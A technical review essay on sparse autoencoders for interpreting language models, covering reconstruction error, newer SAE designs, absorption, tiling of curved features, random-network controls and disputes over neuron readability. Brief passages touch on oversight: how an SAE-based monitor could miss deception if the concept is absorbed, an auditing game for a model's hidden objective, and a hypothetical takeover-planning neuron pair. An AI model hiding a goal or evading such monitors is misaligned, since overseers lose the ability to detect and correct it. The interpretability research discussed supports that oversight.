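In a Gated SAE, one part of the encoder determines which latents are active and another estimates their strengths, with the sparsity penalty applied only to the first. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call the result a Pareto improvement, meaning a better trade-off between sparsity and error than earlier methods offered. TopK drops the penalty, and JumpReLU penalises the number of active latents directly, using an approximate gradient.

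Newer SAE designs raised the model's loss much less than the original ReLU design did. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for three SAEs of equal width on Pythia-160M, a small open model. The ReLU SAE, with 122 active latents per token, raised the loss by 0.404 nats. JumpReLU raised it by 0.116 nats with 155 active latents, and TopK by 0.125 with 160. The newer SAEs had about 30 percent more active latents, but that can hardly explain a loss increase about 70 percent smaller. However, Shi and colleagues point out that when people rated latents without knowing which design they came from, the new ones were about as interpretable as the old.

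Yin and colleagues then asked whether a still better activation function would help, and let training find it. Their Rational SAE uses a ratio of two polynomials, with negative outputs set to zero. All latents share the same function, which has 18 coefficients and two scaling constants. The researchers started from released SAEs, copied their weights, set the coefficients to imitate the original function, and trained everything further while holding L0 nearly constant. This took at most about 25 minutes per training run on one consumer graphics card. Squared error fell in all eight of their main comparisons:

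| Model | Original SAE | L0 | Fall in squared error | Loss gap before and after (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | ReLU | 51 | 3.0% | 0.142 → 0.101 |
| GPT-2 small | TopK | 32 | 9.3% | 0.114 → 0.096 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 501 | 75.4% | 0.114 → 0.018 |
| Pythia-160M | JumpReLU | 314 | 5.0% | 0.036 → 0.035 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 640 | 13.3% | 0.010 → 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 1,272 | 69.2% | 0.031 → 0.016 |
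| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU | 712 | 0.9% | 0.016 → 0.016 |
| Gemma-2-2B | TopK | 640 | 4.9% | 0.031 → 0.031 |

The two largest gains come from ReLU SAEs with 501 and 1,272 active latents per token, far above the most readable range of about 20 to 200. SAEs with fewer active latents also improved, but by less. For a ReLU SAE on Pythia-160M with about 40 active latents, the error fell by 25 percent and the loss gap by 42 percent.

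Extra training explains little of the improvement on ReLU SAEs. When Yin and colleagues repeated the procedure with the activation function frozen, the error of one SAE fell only from 2.60 to 2.54, compared with 1.69 when the function was trainable. The learned function has a smooth jump near zero, much like the one JumpReLU has by design, so most of the gain seems to recover what the 2024 designs had already achieved. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the gains over JumpReLU and TopK were roughly a tenth as large, so the activation function probably accounts for little of the error that modern SAEs still have. Yin and colleagues checked that probes on the full dictionary were as accurate as before (93.71 percent against 93.69), but otherwise did not study whether the latents were easier to interpret.

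### A few enormous values

The enormous values that inflate variance explained also distort training, and they occur especially on the first token of a sequence. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that activations at the start of a sequence are about 14 times as long as ordinary ones in Gemma-2-2B and about 55 times as long in Qwen2.5-3B. Training minimises the square of the error, so in the Qwen model an error of the same relative size adds about 3,000 times as much to the loss on such a token as on an ordinary one.

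Most of this excess lies along a single direction, v. One latent pointing along v could reproduce it, but so could two latents tilted to either side. If u is any direction at right angles to v:

```
d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u
d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u
(d₁ + d₂) / (2 cos θ) = v
```

The sideways parts cancel, so both solutions have zero error, and training a TopK SAE with room for both latents favors neither solution. Delisle and Tan found that in three of their models, TopK SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active latents on such tokens to help rebuild v, leaving about one to represent the rest of the activation.

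Removing the L1 penalty had made this worse. The tilted pair needs a total strength of 1/cos θ, while one aligned latent needs only 1, so an L1 penalty favours the aligned latent. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points and compared the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. With ReLU and the L1 penalty, all 50 had a close match in the other runs, compared with about three with TopK. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK was an easy fix. It raised the share with a match from 6 to 95 percent but changed the error by less than one percent, so standard measures of error would never have revealed the fault.

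Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. With the same number of active latents, this cut the downstream loss gap by 0.6 to 43.8 percent, depending on the model. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B but only by 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other models. Even in Qwen, about 22 percent of the variance outside that direction remained unexplained.

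The effect on readability was mixed. The researchers measured it with automated interpretability, in which one language model describes each latent from examples and a second uses the description to predict where the latent will be active. For the most important latents, scores rose on GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen but fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The average accuracy of sparse probes changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Some released SAEs already avoid much of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs rescale every activation to a standard size before encoding it, so bypassing the dominant direction would presumably help them less.

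### Training on the model's output

Squared error does not measure how later layers use an activation. Apollo Research argued in its 2024 paper *Identifying functionally important features with end-to-end sparse dictionary learning* that minimising it is the wrong goal, because a feature's effect on squared error may be a poor guide to its importance for the network's performance. The paper proposed splicing the SAE into the model during training and minimising the difference between the model's predictions with and without the SAE, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Apollo Research reported that the resulting SAEs explained more of the model's performance with fewer active latents and were no less interpretable.

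This kind of training needs about four times as much computation, since every step runs the language model both with and without the SAE. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper way. The SAE trains on squared error as usual, and only the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5 and 10 percent of a typical training run, use a combined loss:

```
loss = ½ · (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)
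```

The factor α changes with every batch to keep the KL and squared error terms the same size. The squared error has to stay in the loss because many different activations can lead to the same predictions, so the reconstructions of an SAE trained on KL alone drift away from the original activations.

This finetuning cut the downstream loss gap by 20 to 50 percent. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of the four sparsity levels Karvonen tried, and did worse only at the one with the fewest active latents (20). Chen et al. (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, cut the gap by a similar 30 to 55 percent by instead adjusting the language model slightly to work with a finished SAE. The drawback is that researchers then study a model that differs from the original.

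Karvonen also found that different fixes overlap. A small correction layer placed after the SAE achieved about 60 percent of the gain from finetuning, as did a different kind of correction layer. An adjustment to the SAE's weights confined to two dimensions (a rank-2 change) achieved more than half. But adding a correction layer to an SAE that had already been finetuned gained almost nothing. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct. This is good evidence that part of the gap is an engineering fault. It also suggests that these fixes soon reach their limit, since half or more of the gap remained and a second fix barely reduced it.

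If the method worked equally well on the Gemma-2-2B SAE in the worked example above, the increase in the model's loss would fall from 0.0886 nats to between 0.044 and 0.071 nats. Under the same rough scaling assumption as before, the equivalent pretraining compute would rise from 57 percent to at most about 75 percent.

The benefit to interpretation was again uneven. On SAEBench, finetuned ReLU SAEs did better at sparse probing and at changing one fact about an entity, such as a city's location, without changing others. They did worse at removing spurious correlations from a classifier. TopK SAEs showed smaller changes in both directions. SAEs trained end to end from the start had loss gaps similar to those of the finetuned ones, but scored notably worse on several tests, including one for absorption. Two SAEs can therefore degrade a model's predictions by similar amounts and still have quite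 different latents. Karvonen acknowledges that the end-to-end latents could be closer to what the model computes but harder to interpret with current tests.

### Better search and larger dictionaries

Some of the error comes from the encoder, not the dictionary. An SAE's encoder picks all the latents in one step, which is fast but approximate. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a slower algorithm that picks them one at a time. It starts with the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and looks for the best match to what remains. It re-estimates all the strengths after each pick and stops when it has k latents. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, this improved the reconstruction without any change to the dictionary, and earlier studies had found the same with other SAEs. However, a stronger search may pick up information the model itself can't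 access, which is the risk that led Bricken and colleagues to prefer the SAE.

A larger dictionary is the most obvious remedy, but for some time much of the extra capacity went unused. In very wide SAEs, up to 90 percent of the latents could end up dead, meaning that they never became active. Shi and colleagues describe a two-part fix that initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and trains dead latents on the error that the active ones leave. With both changes, only 7 percent of the latents were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE that OpenAI trained on GPT-4.

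More recent work has mainly reduced the resources needed to train wide dictionaries. Goodfire saved memory by storing some of the numbers used in training at lower precision and recomputing others when needed. This let it train an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on a single data-centre GPU. That test lasted only 200 steps, so it shows only that training at this width is possible. Goodfire measured quality up to 524,288 latents, and sparse probes did no better with more latents. Their AUROC stayed between 0.775 and 0.792, while an ordinary probe on the original activations scored 0.926. Wider SAEs also did worse on rare tokens with very large activations, which Goodfire had left out of training. Going from 32,768 to 131,072 latents raised the error on these tokens from about 3 to 17 times the error on ordinary tokens, even at full precision.

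*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, so the millions in the title are presumably a total over many layers and several places within each layer. On the outputs of attention sublayers, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably than the smaller ones at the same L0. The paper is a useful public release, but it does not show that dictionaries of millions of latents reduce the error.

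### Changes that aim at readable latents

Several known faults of SAEs barely show up in the reconstruction error, and absorption is the clearest case. Suppose a model has one direction for words beginning with S and another for snakes. If the SAE has a separate latent for each direction, both must be active on the word "snake". If the snake latent's direction also includes the S direction, that latent alone gives the same reconstruction, so training for sparsity favours this and the S latent is inactive on "snake". *A Is for Absorption* documented the fault by testing latents on first letters, where the right answer is known for every token.

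Matryoshka SAEs address this by training several nested dictionaries at once. In Goodfire's version, the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192 and all 32,768 must each reconstruct the activation on their own. A small dictionary has little room for a snake latent, so its S latent has to be active on "snake" too. Smith and colleagues called this a fairly incremental change that seemed to have made substantial progress on absorption and composition. It should make the full reconstruction somewhat less accurate, because training no longer optimizes for that alone.

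A poorly chosen L0 can cause similar problems. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that if L0 is too low, an SAE mixes correlated features in its latents. Researchers usually compare designs by plotting error against L0, as if every L0 were equally valid. If there is a correct L0, an SAE can look good on such a plot and still have the wrong latents.

Smith and colleagues deliberately gave up some accuracy in an experiment on high-frequency latents. Both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs tend to have some latents that are active on more than about a tenth of all tokens, and these are often hard to interpret. The standard penalty doesn't discourage them, because it depends only on the average number of active latents. Writing pᵢ for the share of tokens on which latent i is active, the team's change was in outline:

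```
standard penalty:  λ · Σ pᵢ
new penalty:       λ · Σ (pᵢ + pᵢ² / p₀)
```

The constant p₀ is the frequency above which the second term dominates. Under the standard penalty, one latent that is active on half of all tokens is penalized as much as 50 latents that are each active on 1 percent. With p₀ at 0.1, the penalty is 3.0 for the single latent and 0.55 for the 50 together, leaving out λ.

The DeepMind researchers tried this on Gemma 2 9B IT with about 131,000 latents. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with an ordinary JumpReLU SAE at the same L0, but it still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Nearly all the high-frequency latents disappeared, and the rest of the frequency distribution hardly changed. Automated interpretability scores did not clearly improve when every latent counted equally. The team argued for weighting each latent by how often it is active, since a researcher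 who looks at a random token is more likely to see a frequently active latent. With this weighting, the new SAEs tended to score higher than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs scored highest at low L0.

The researchers doubted whether this was an improvement. They had not tested the new SAEs on steering or probing, and some of the frequent latents may represent something real that nobody has interpreted yet. The penalty might also just split an uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are equally uninterpretable. Still, someone who judged the two designs by error alone would have rejected the new one without examining its latents.

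### Whether the turn against SAEs went too far

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, co-author of *Sparse but Wrong*, thinks the field has overcorrected. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso concedes that SAEs explain only about 80 percent of the variance, that many latents are uninterpretable, and that SAEs did not help with the author's own research. But many latents are interpretable, and Garriga-Alonso considers SAEs the best attempt so far to find the concepts a language model uses. Garriga-Alonso argues that researchers should keep trying to get SAEs right because fully understanding a model requires finding those concepts.

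The essay suggests letting the encoder use earlier tokens when it picks latents, perhaps guided by the model's own attention. It also suggests choosing latents with reinforcement learning instead of the usual gradient methods, and continually adding new latents during training while discarding those that don't help. These ideas are plausible because today's encoders are so simple, but the essay includes no experiments showing how much error they would remove.

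One synthetic test suggests that SAE training could be much improved. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs to artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9 percent of them. Since the data did contain features to find, the failure points to the training method, which supports Garriga-Alonso's diagnosis. The low recovery rate is still a discouraging result for existing SAEs.

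The repairs with published results support the optimists less than one might expect from their number. The largest reductions in error came from fixing old ReLU SAEs or from models with an extreme dominant direction, and nobody has shown that the separate gains add up on a well-built modern SAE. Garriga-Alonso also raises a possibility beyond engineering, that SAEs will start to work well only once researchers replace the assumption that models store concepts as directions in superposition.

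## The case that sparse dictionaries are the wrong model of activations

An SAE can succeed completely only if every activation is a sum of a few directions from one fixed list and training for sparsity finds that list. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* explains that if the strong linear representation hypothesis holds and every direction has a single meaning, a large enough catalogue of features would be a complete description of the model.

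Some critics argue that sparsity selects the wrong directions even where the right ones exist, and others argue that no list of right directions exists. A different training objective might address the first objection, but addressing the second would require a different kind of dictionary.

### What the sparsity objective rewards

As with the snake latent described earlier, sparsity rewards absorption even where the theory is exactly true, and a case with numbers shows by how much. Suppose a model has a direction g for computer code and a direction s for Python, both of length 1 and at right angles. Ten percent of tokens are code in other languages, with activation g. Another two percent are Python, with activation g + s, because Python is also code. An SAE with two latents could learn either of these dictionaries:

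| Dictionary | Active on other code | Active on Python | Average active latents | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g and s | g at 1 | g at 1, s at 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| g and (g + s)/√2 | g at 1 | (g + s)/√2 at √2 | 0.12 | 0.128 |

Both reconstruct every activation perfectly. The second is sparser whether one counts active latents or adds up their strengths, so any sparsity penalty favours it. A one-step encoder can also produce it without difficulty:

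```
code latent:    ReLU((g − s) · x)   = 1 on other code, 0 on Python
Python latent:  ReLU(√2 · s · x)    = 0 on other code, √2 on Python
```

The code latent now does not activate on Python, which makes up a sixth of all code. A researcher who looked at the texts that do activate it would see only code and would probably label it "code". Anyone who then used it to filter code out of a dataset would leave all the Python in.

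Splitting follows from the same incentive when the dictionary is larger. Suppose all code is in one of 20 languages, each with its own direction. A dictionary with one latent for code in general and one for each language has 21 latents, two of which are active on each token of code. If each language latent also includes the code direction, the general latent can be dropped, leaving 20 latents with only one active on each token.

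Unrelated concepts can also merge into a single latent. If a text always mentions one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, a dictionary with 20 latents can describe every case with two active at a time. A dictionary with 100 latents can have one for each combination, such as "red square", and use only one at a time. Nothing in the objective stops dictionaries from becoming more detailed until they reach the useless extreme that Gao and colleagues described, in which every possible activation has its own latent.

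These examples are evidence against the training objective more than against the theory of superposition, since the activations in all of them are sparse sums of directions. Training for sparsity relies on the assumption that the model uses the sparsest accurate description of its activations, and in these examples it doesn't. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by changing the objective, which fits this reading.

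### Dictionaries that change with size and random seed

If there were one correct list of features and SAEs found it, two SAEs trained on the same layer should largely agree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this on SAEs of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some added information that the smaller SAE had missed, while others carried information that its own latents already captured.

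They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that many of the first SAE's latents could be broken into parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into latents for concepts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and the latents of large ones were often not basic units, so there is no obvious size at which a dictionary lists the model's own concepts.

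The features an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on one sublayer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the latents appeared in both runs. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs.

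Part of this instability is probably an engineering fault, since Delisle and Tan removed most of it among the most important latents in GPT-2 by adding a small L1 penalty. But their result is weak evidence about the tens of thousands of rarer latents that make up most of a large dictionary.

Artificial data can show whether a wrong dictionary can reconstruct well when a right one exists. In the synthetic test from the previous section, Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active in each activation. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0, and counted a feature as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

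When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 of the 3,200. The ordinary TopK design found 99.9 percent of the features. When feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million tokens to about 6 in 100, all four designs explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the features, while the other three found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

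The low figures suggest that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether a dictionary is right, but TopK's near-perfect score shows that the failure isn't inevitable when the features really are independent directions. The test may also have been harder than reality, because the number of active features was a fifth of the number of dimensions, while the SAEs that the same researchers trained on Gemma-2-2B used 80 to 320 latents for 2,304 dimensions, or 3 to 14 percent. It was easier than reality in another way, because its features occurred independently of one another and so gave the SAEs no hierarchy to absorb.

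### Concepts on circles and curved surfaces

A more basic objection is that some concepts are not single directions. Engels, Michaud and others reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months in another. They intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use them for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes four days after Friday.

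A latent can only represent one direction at varying strength, which is a ray from the origin. Seven latents could reproduce seven points on a circle exactly, but nothing in the dictionary would record that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. For a quantity that varies continuously, such as the time of day, the SAE also makes errors. Suppose n latents point at evenly spaced places on the circle, only the nearest one is active, and all positions are equally common. The average share of the squared length that the SAE misses is then:

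```
missed share = ½ · (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n))
```

This comes to 5.0 percent with 8 latents, 1.3 percent with 16 and 0.3 percent with 32. The latents tile the circle, each covering a short arc.

Four latents could reconstruct the points perfectly if two could be active at once, since any point in a plane is a combination of a horizontal and a vertical part. But that doubles the number of active latents, and each latent would represent a coordinate instead of a time. A sparsity penalty pushes towards tiling when the dictionary has enough latents.

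Finer tiling requires more additional latents as the number of dimensions grows. Halving the distance between neighbouring tiles cuts the squared error to about a quarter, but it takes twice as many latents on a curve, four times as many on a surface, and eight times as many on a three-dimensional shape. Whatever the tiles miss becomes part of the reconstruction error and is one possible source of its nonlinear part.

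Tiling would also explain some of the faults described above. A larger dictionary cuts the same curve into shorter pieces, which looks like splitting. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, every rotation of the tiles gives the same average error, so the random starting values decide where one latent stops and the next begins. Can Rager, an interpretability researcher, wrote in May 2026 that the tiling perspective explains many common problems with SAEs. Goodfire shared the post and wrote the same day that SAEs can still capture curved geometry, though not in the way one might expect.

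Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, favours dictionaries whose entries are small subspaces instead of single directions. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, one such method uses a few dimensions to represent a rabbit in a vision model, with the ears in one place and the face in another. For a video of a walking wolf, the activity in the recovered subspace moves as the wolf does.

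Allowing features to have several dimensions keeps more of the original theory than its critics sometimes imply. An activation can still be a sum of a few parts from a large list. A circle lies in a plane, so it contradicts the idea that every feature is one-dimensional, but not the idea that models combine features by adding them. Nobody has settled how many of a model's concepts need more than one dimension. Days and months are striking cases partly because people already know that they form a cycle.

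### SAEs on random networks, and SAEs with random parts

Two groups of researchers found that if SAEs fail because activations lack the structure that SAEs assume, the usual metrics might not detect the failure.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (January 2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested what SAEs find in a model that has learned nothing. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on activations from trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from versions of each model with randomly redrawn weights, and from each model as it was before training. As a further control, they trained the same kind of SAE on the trained models' activations when random noise replaced each token's embedding, the vector that normally identifies the token.

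On Pythia-6.9B, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar, except for the effect on next-token loss, which is uninformative for a randomised model because its predictions are very poor with or without an SAE.

An obvious explanation is that text is sparse. Most words are rare, and a random network gives the same token a similar activation each time. An SAE can therefore find a latent for that token, and a language model can easily describe the latent. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the latents were becoming more abstract. In randomised models it stayed low, and the latents kept responding to one or a few tokens.

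So the SAEs did find something different in trained models, but the standard scores did not reflect it. The result also depends on model size and the kind of data. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively poorly. Bricken and colleagues had seen a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer model, and an earlier study of chess models found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

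In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues put the randomness in the SAE instead of the model. They used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the random starting weights determine which inputs each latent responds to, and the SAE learns only thresholds and decoder directions.
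- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.

Their main comparison looks bad for SAEs:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Causal editing is the SAEBench task of changing one fact about an entity and leaving the others alone.

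At least the reconstruction and editing figures come from the soft-frozen SAE, which is much less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r can be written as:

```
d = 0.8 · r + 0.6 · u
```

The SAE can choose any direction u at right angles to r, and its encoder is unrestricted. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent that reaches 0.6 with a useful direction has learned a lot.

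The fully frozen SAEs are a stricter test, and they did worse. They explained 58 to 60 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for the fully trained SAE, and scored about 0.57 to 0.63 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 or more. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

Freezing part of the SAE affected sparse probing least. With 225 active latents, the fully trained SAE and the one with a frozen decoder both scored 0.70, while the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Guessing gives 0.50. The researchers attribute this to chance, arguing that among tens of thousands of latents, some will happen to match almost any concept. This seriously weakens the claim that a good single-latent probe shows an SAE has found the model's own concept.

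Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves, which seems right. If a random dictionary can nearly pass a test, the test can't show whether a trained dictionary's latents are meaningful. That would take a test on which real features and accidental ones score differently, and the token-spread measure from the random-network study is only a first step toward one.

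### Cammarata's claim that neurons are already readable

All these arguments assume that individual neurons are too confusing to study directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, disputes this, although Cammarata had helped establish the view it rejects. If a network's neurons already have readable roles, then an SAE applied to the sublayers that contain them replaces something readable with an inexact copy.

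The argument starts with InceptionV1, an old image model that supplied some of the best-known examples of superposition. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took as a sign that the network packs unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and pointed flames, and rounded shapes inhibit it.

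In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to read. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no neuron in the later layers reads that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had seemed interpretable, but Cammarata found that 99 to 100 percent were interpretable after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

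For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can take large positive or negative values, and each side of a neuron's range is called a pole. The audit estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related uses as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some Bengali text, and to encoded web addresses that contained "pr" words once decoded.

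### Objections to the neuron claim

The essay contrasts the 90 percent with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent, from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023. The two figures are not directly comparable, as the newsletter writer thezvi points out. The old one is for GPT-2 XL and seems to count the 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons whose automatic descriptions explained more than half the variation in their activity, a count that appears in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The new one is for another model and counts poles, rather than neurons, that have one main job.

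A fairer comparison uses the same model. The Hindustan Times reported that Cammarata, now using modern AI tools, judges about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons to have one main meaning, with a sampling error of only about four percentage points either way. The network has not changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. We can't tell from the two percentages alone how much each contributed.

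Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Cammarata concedes part of this in a note, saying that the share depends on how far one counts weak activations and what one considers a single thing. In a passage quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata goes further, calling monosemanticity "almost the wrong question" and preferring to ask what a neuron lets through and keeps out. That may be a better way to study neurons, but it makes the 90 percent harder to interpret, because a sufficiently inventive observer can find something in common among almost any set of texts.

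A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on new text is less open to that charge. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's November companion study, on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Given a neuron's written description, a judge model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison passages were random texts, so this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted activity simulated from its description, which reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage. They also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

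The neuron approach also has an approximation error. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. In the earlier worked example, splicing one SAE into Gemma-2-2B raised loss by 2.85 percent. The models and interventions are too different to rank the two methods, and an SAE usually replaces only one layer. Still, weak activations that matter little on average could matter on a rare input, and researchers have the same worry about an SAE's error.

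Nanda also doubts that readable parts would add up to a complete picture. In his example, as reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata answers that understanding compounds, because each neuron researchers explain constrains the explanations of its neighbours. That is plausible, but the essay calls the most optimistic version of its conclusion highly speculative.

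The claim about neurons also doesn't cover the residual stream, where most of the SAEs in this dispute operate. Neurons belong to a transformer's MLP sublayers, and the residual stream has none. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is correct, Cammarata could be right about neurons while residual-stream SAEs still address a real problem.

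### Whether a wrong dictionary can still be useful

Defenders of SAEs can accept many of these criticisms and still keep the method, because they can treat an SAE as an approximation that only needs to be accurate enough for the job. Thirty-two tiles are the wrong description of a circle, but they miss only 0.3 percent of the squared length. A researcher who knows about absorption can look for the Python latent as well as the code latent. Where two dictionaries divide the same concepts differently, either may tell a researcher something true about the text.

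The reply works better for some uses than for others. When someone is using latents to look for hypotheses, a latent with an odd boundary does little harm, because other evidence can correct the mistake. A monitor that relies on one latent has no other evidence to correct it. And if the dictionary has absorbed or split the concept of deception, the lack of an active deception latent is weak evidence that deception is absent.

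It also leaves open whether better SAEs would remove these faults. When Google DeepMind's researchers lowered the priority of SAE work, they remarked on how hard it is to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. The examples above suggest why, since an SAE can split a concept for two different reasons. The objective can reward splitting even when the model stores the concept as a single direction, or the concept can lie on a curve that no single latent could cover. The researcher sees several narrow latents for one concept in both cases, but changing the objective would fix only the first.

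## The case that partial reconstruction is enough for discovery

Some researchers want an SAE only as a source of ideas about what a model is doing, which they can then test by other means. On this view, reconstruction error limits how many ideas an SAE can supply, but the ideas it does supply can still be useful. These researchers would also consider Google DeepMind's harmful-intent task a poor test of what SAEs are good for.

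### Marks's reply to Google DeepMind

Marks and Nanda's exchange, which Marks copied to the comments on DeepMind's post, was partly about what the team had tested. Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, had argued that unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, was the only way to learn something new. Nanda replied that people had originally hoped SAEs would not only find concepts nobody had anticipated, but also represent each one crisply and ideally decompose the whole activation. He still thought the first hope was promising, and said his team had tested the other two.

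Marks disagreed, arguing that even if an SAE fully decomposed every activation into understandable latents, a probe on a few of those latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary linear probe. In Marks's view, the experiment tested a claim about classifiers, namely that they generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts.

A probe on SAE latents can fail on new prompts even when the SAE has no reconstruction error. Suppose a perfect SAE has one latent for harmful requests and another for question marks. The harm latent agrees with the labels on 95 percent of the training prompts, because the model and the labellers differ slightly on what counts as harmful. The question-mark latent agrees with the labels on 99 percent, because nearly all the harmless prompts happen to be questions and nearly all the harmful ones are instructions. A probe limited to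 one latent will pick the question-mark latent, then fail on new harmful requests phrased as questions.

Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and decide which ones the probe may use. Someone who did that here would exclude the question-mark latent immediately.

Marks limited the objection to sparse probes, so it doesn't cover DeepMind's linear probe on the full reconstruction. A perfect SAE would reconstruct the activation exactly, so if a linear probe reliably does worse on the reconstruction than on the original activation, that counts against the SAE.

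Marks also argued that when an obvious method outside interpretability beats an SAE at a task, researchers should almost always lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole, because the task turned out not to need it. A linear probe counts as such a method if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. Marks reasoned the same way about an auditing game in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Semantic search, which finds text by meaning, was a good baseline there, and Marks took this almost entirely as evidence that interpretability is less necessary than it had seemed, since people could understand the training data without it.

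This argument defends SAEs by saying the whole field shares the blame, and not everyone on the DeepMind team would have disagreed. Conmy wrote in the same exchange that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general. He also held the compatible view that SAEs had underperformed relative to what the field had invested in them.

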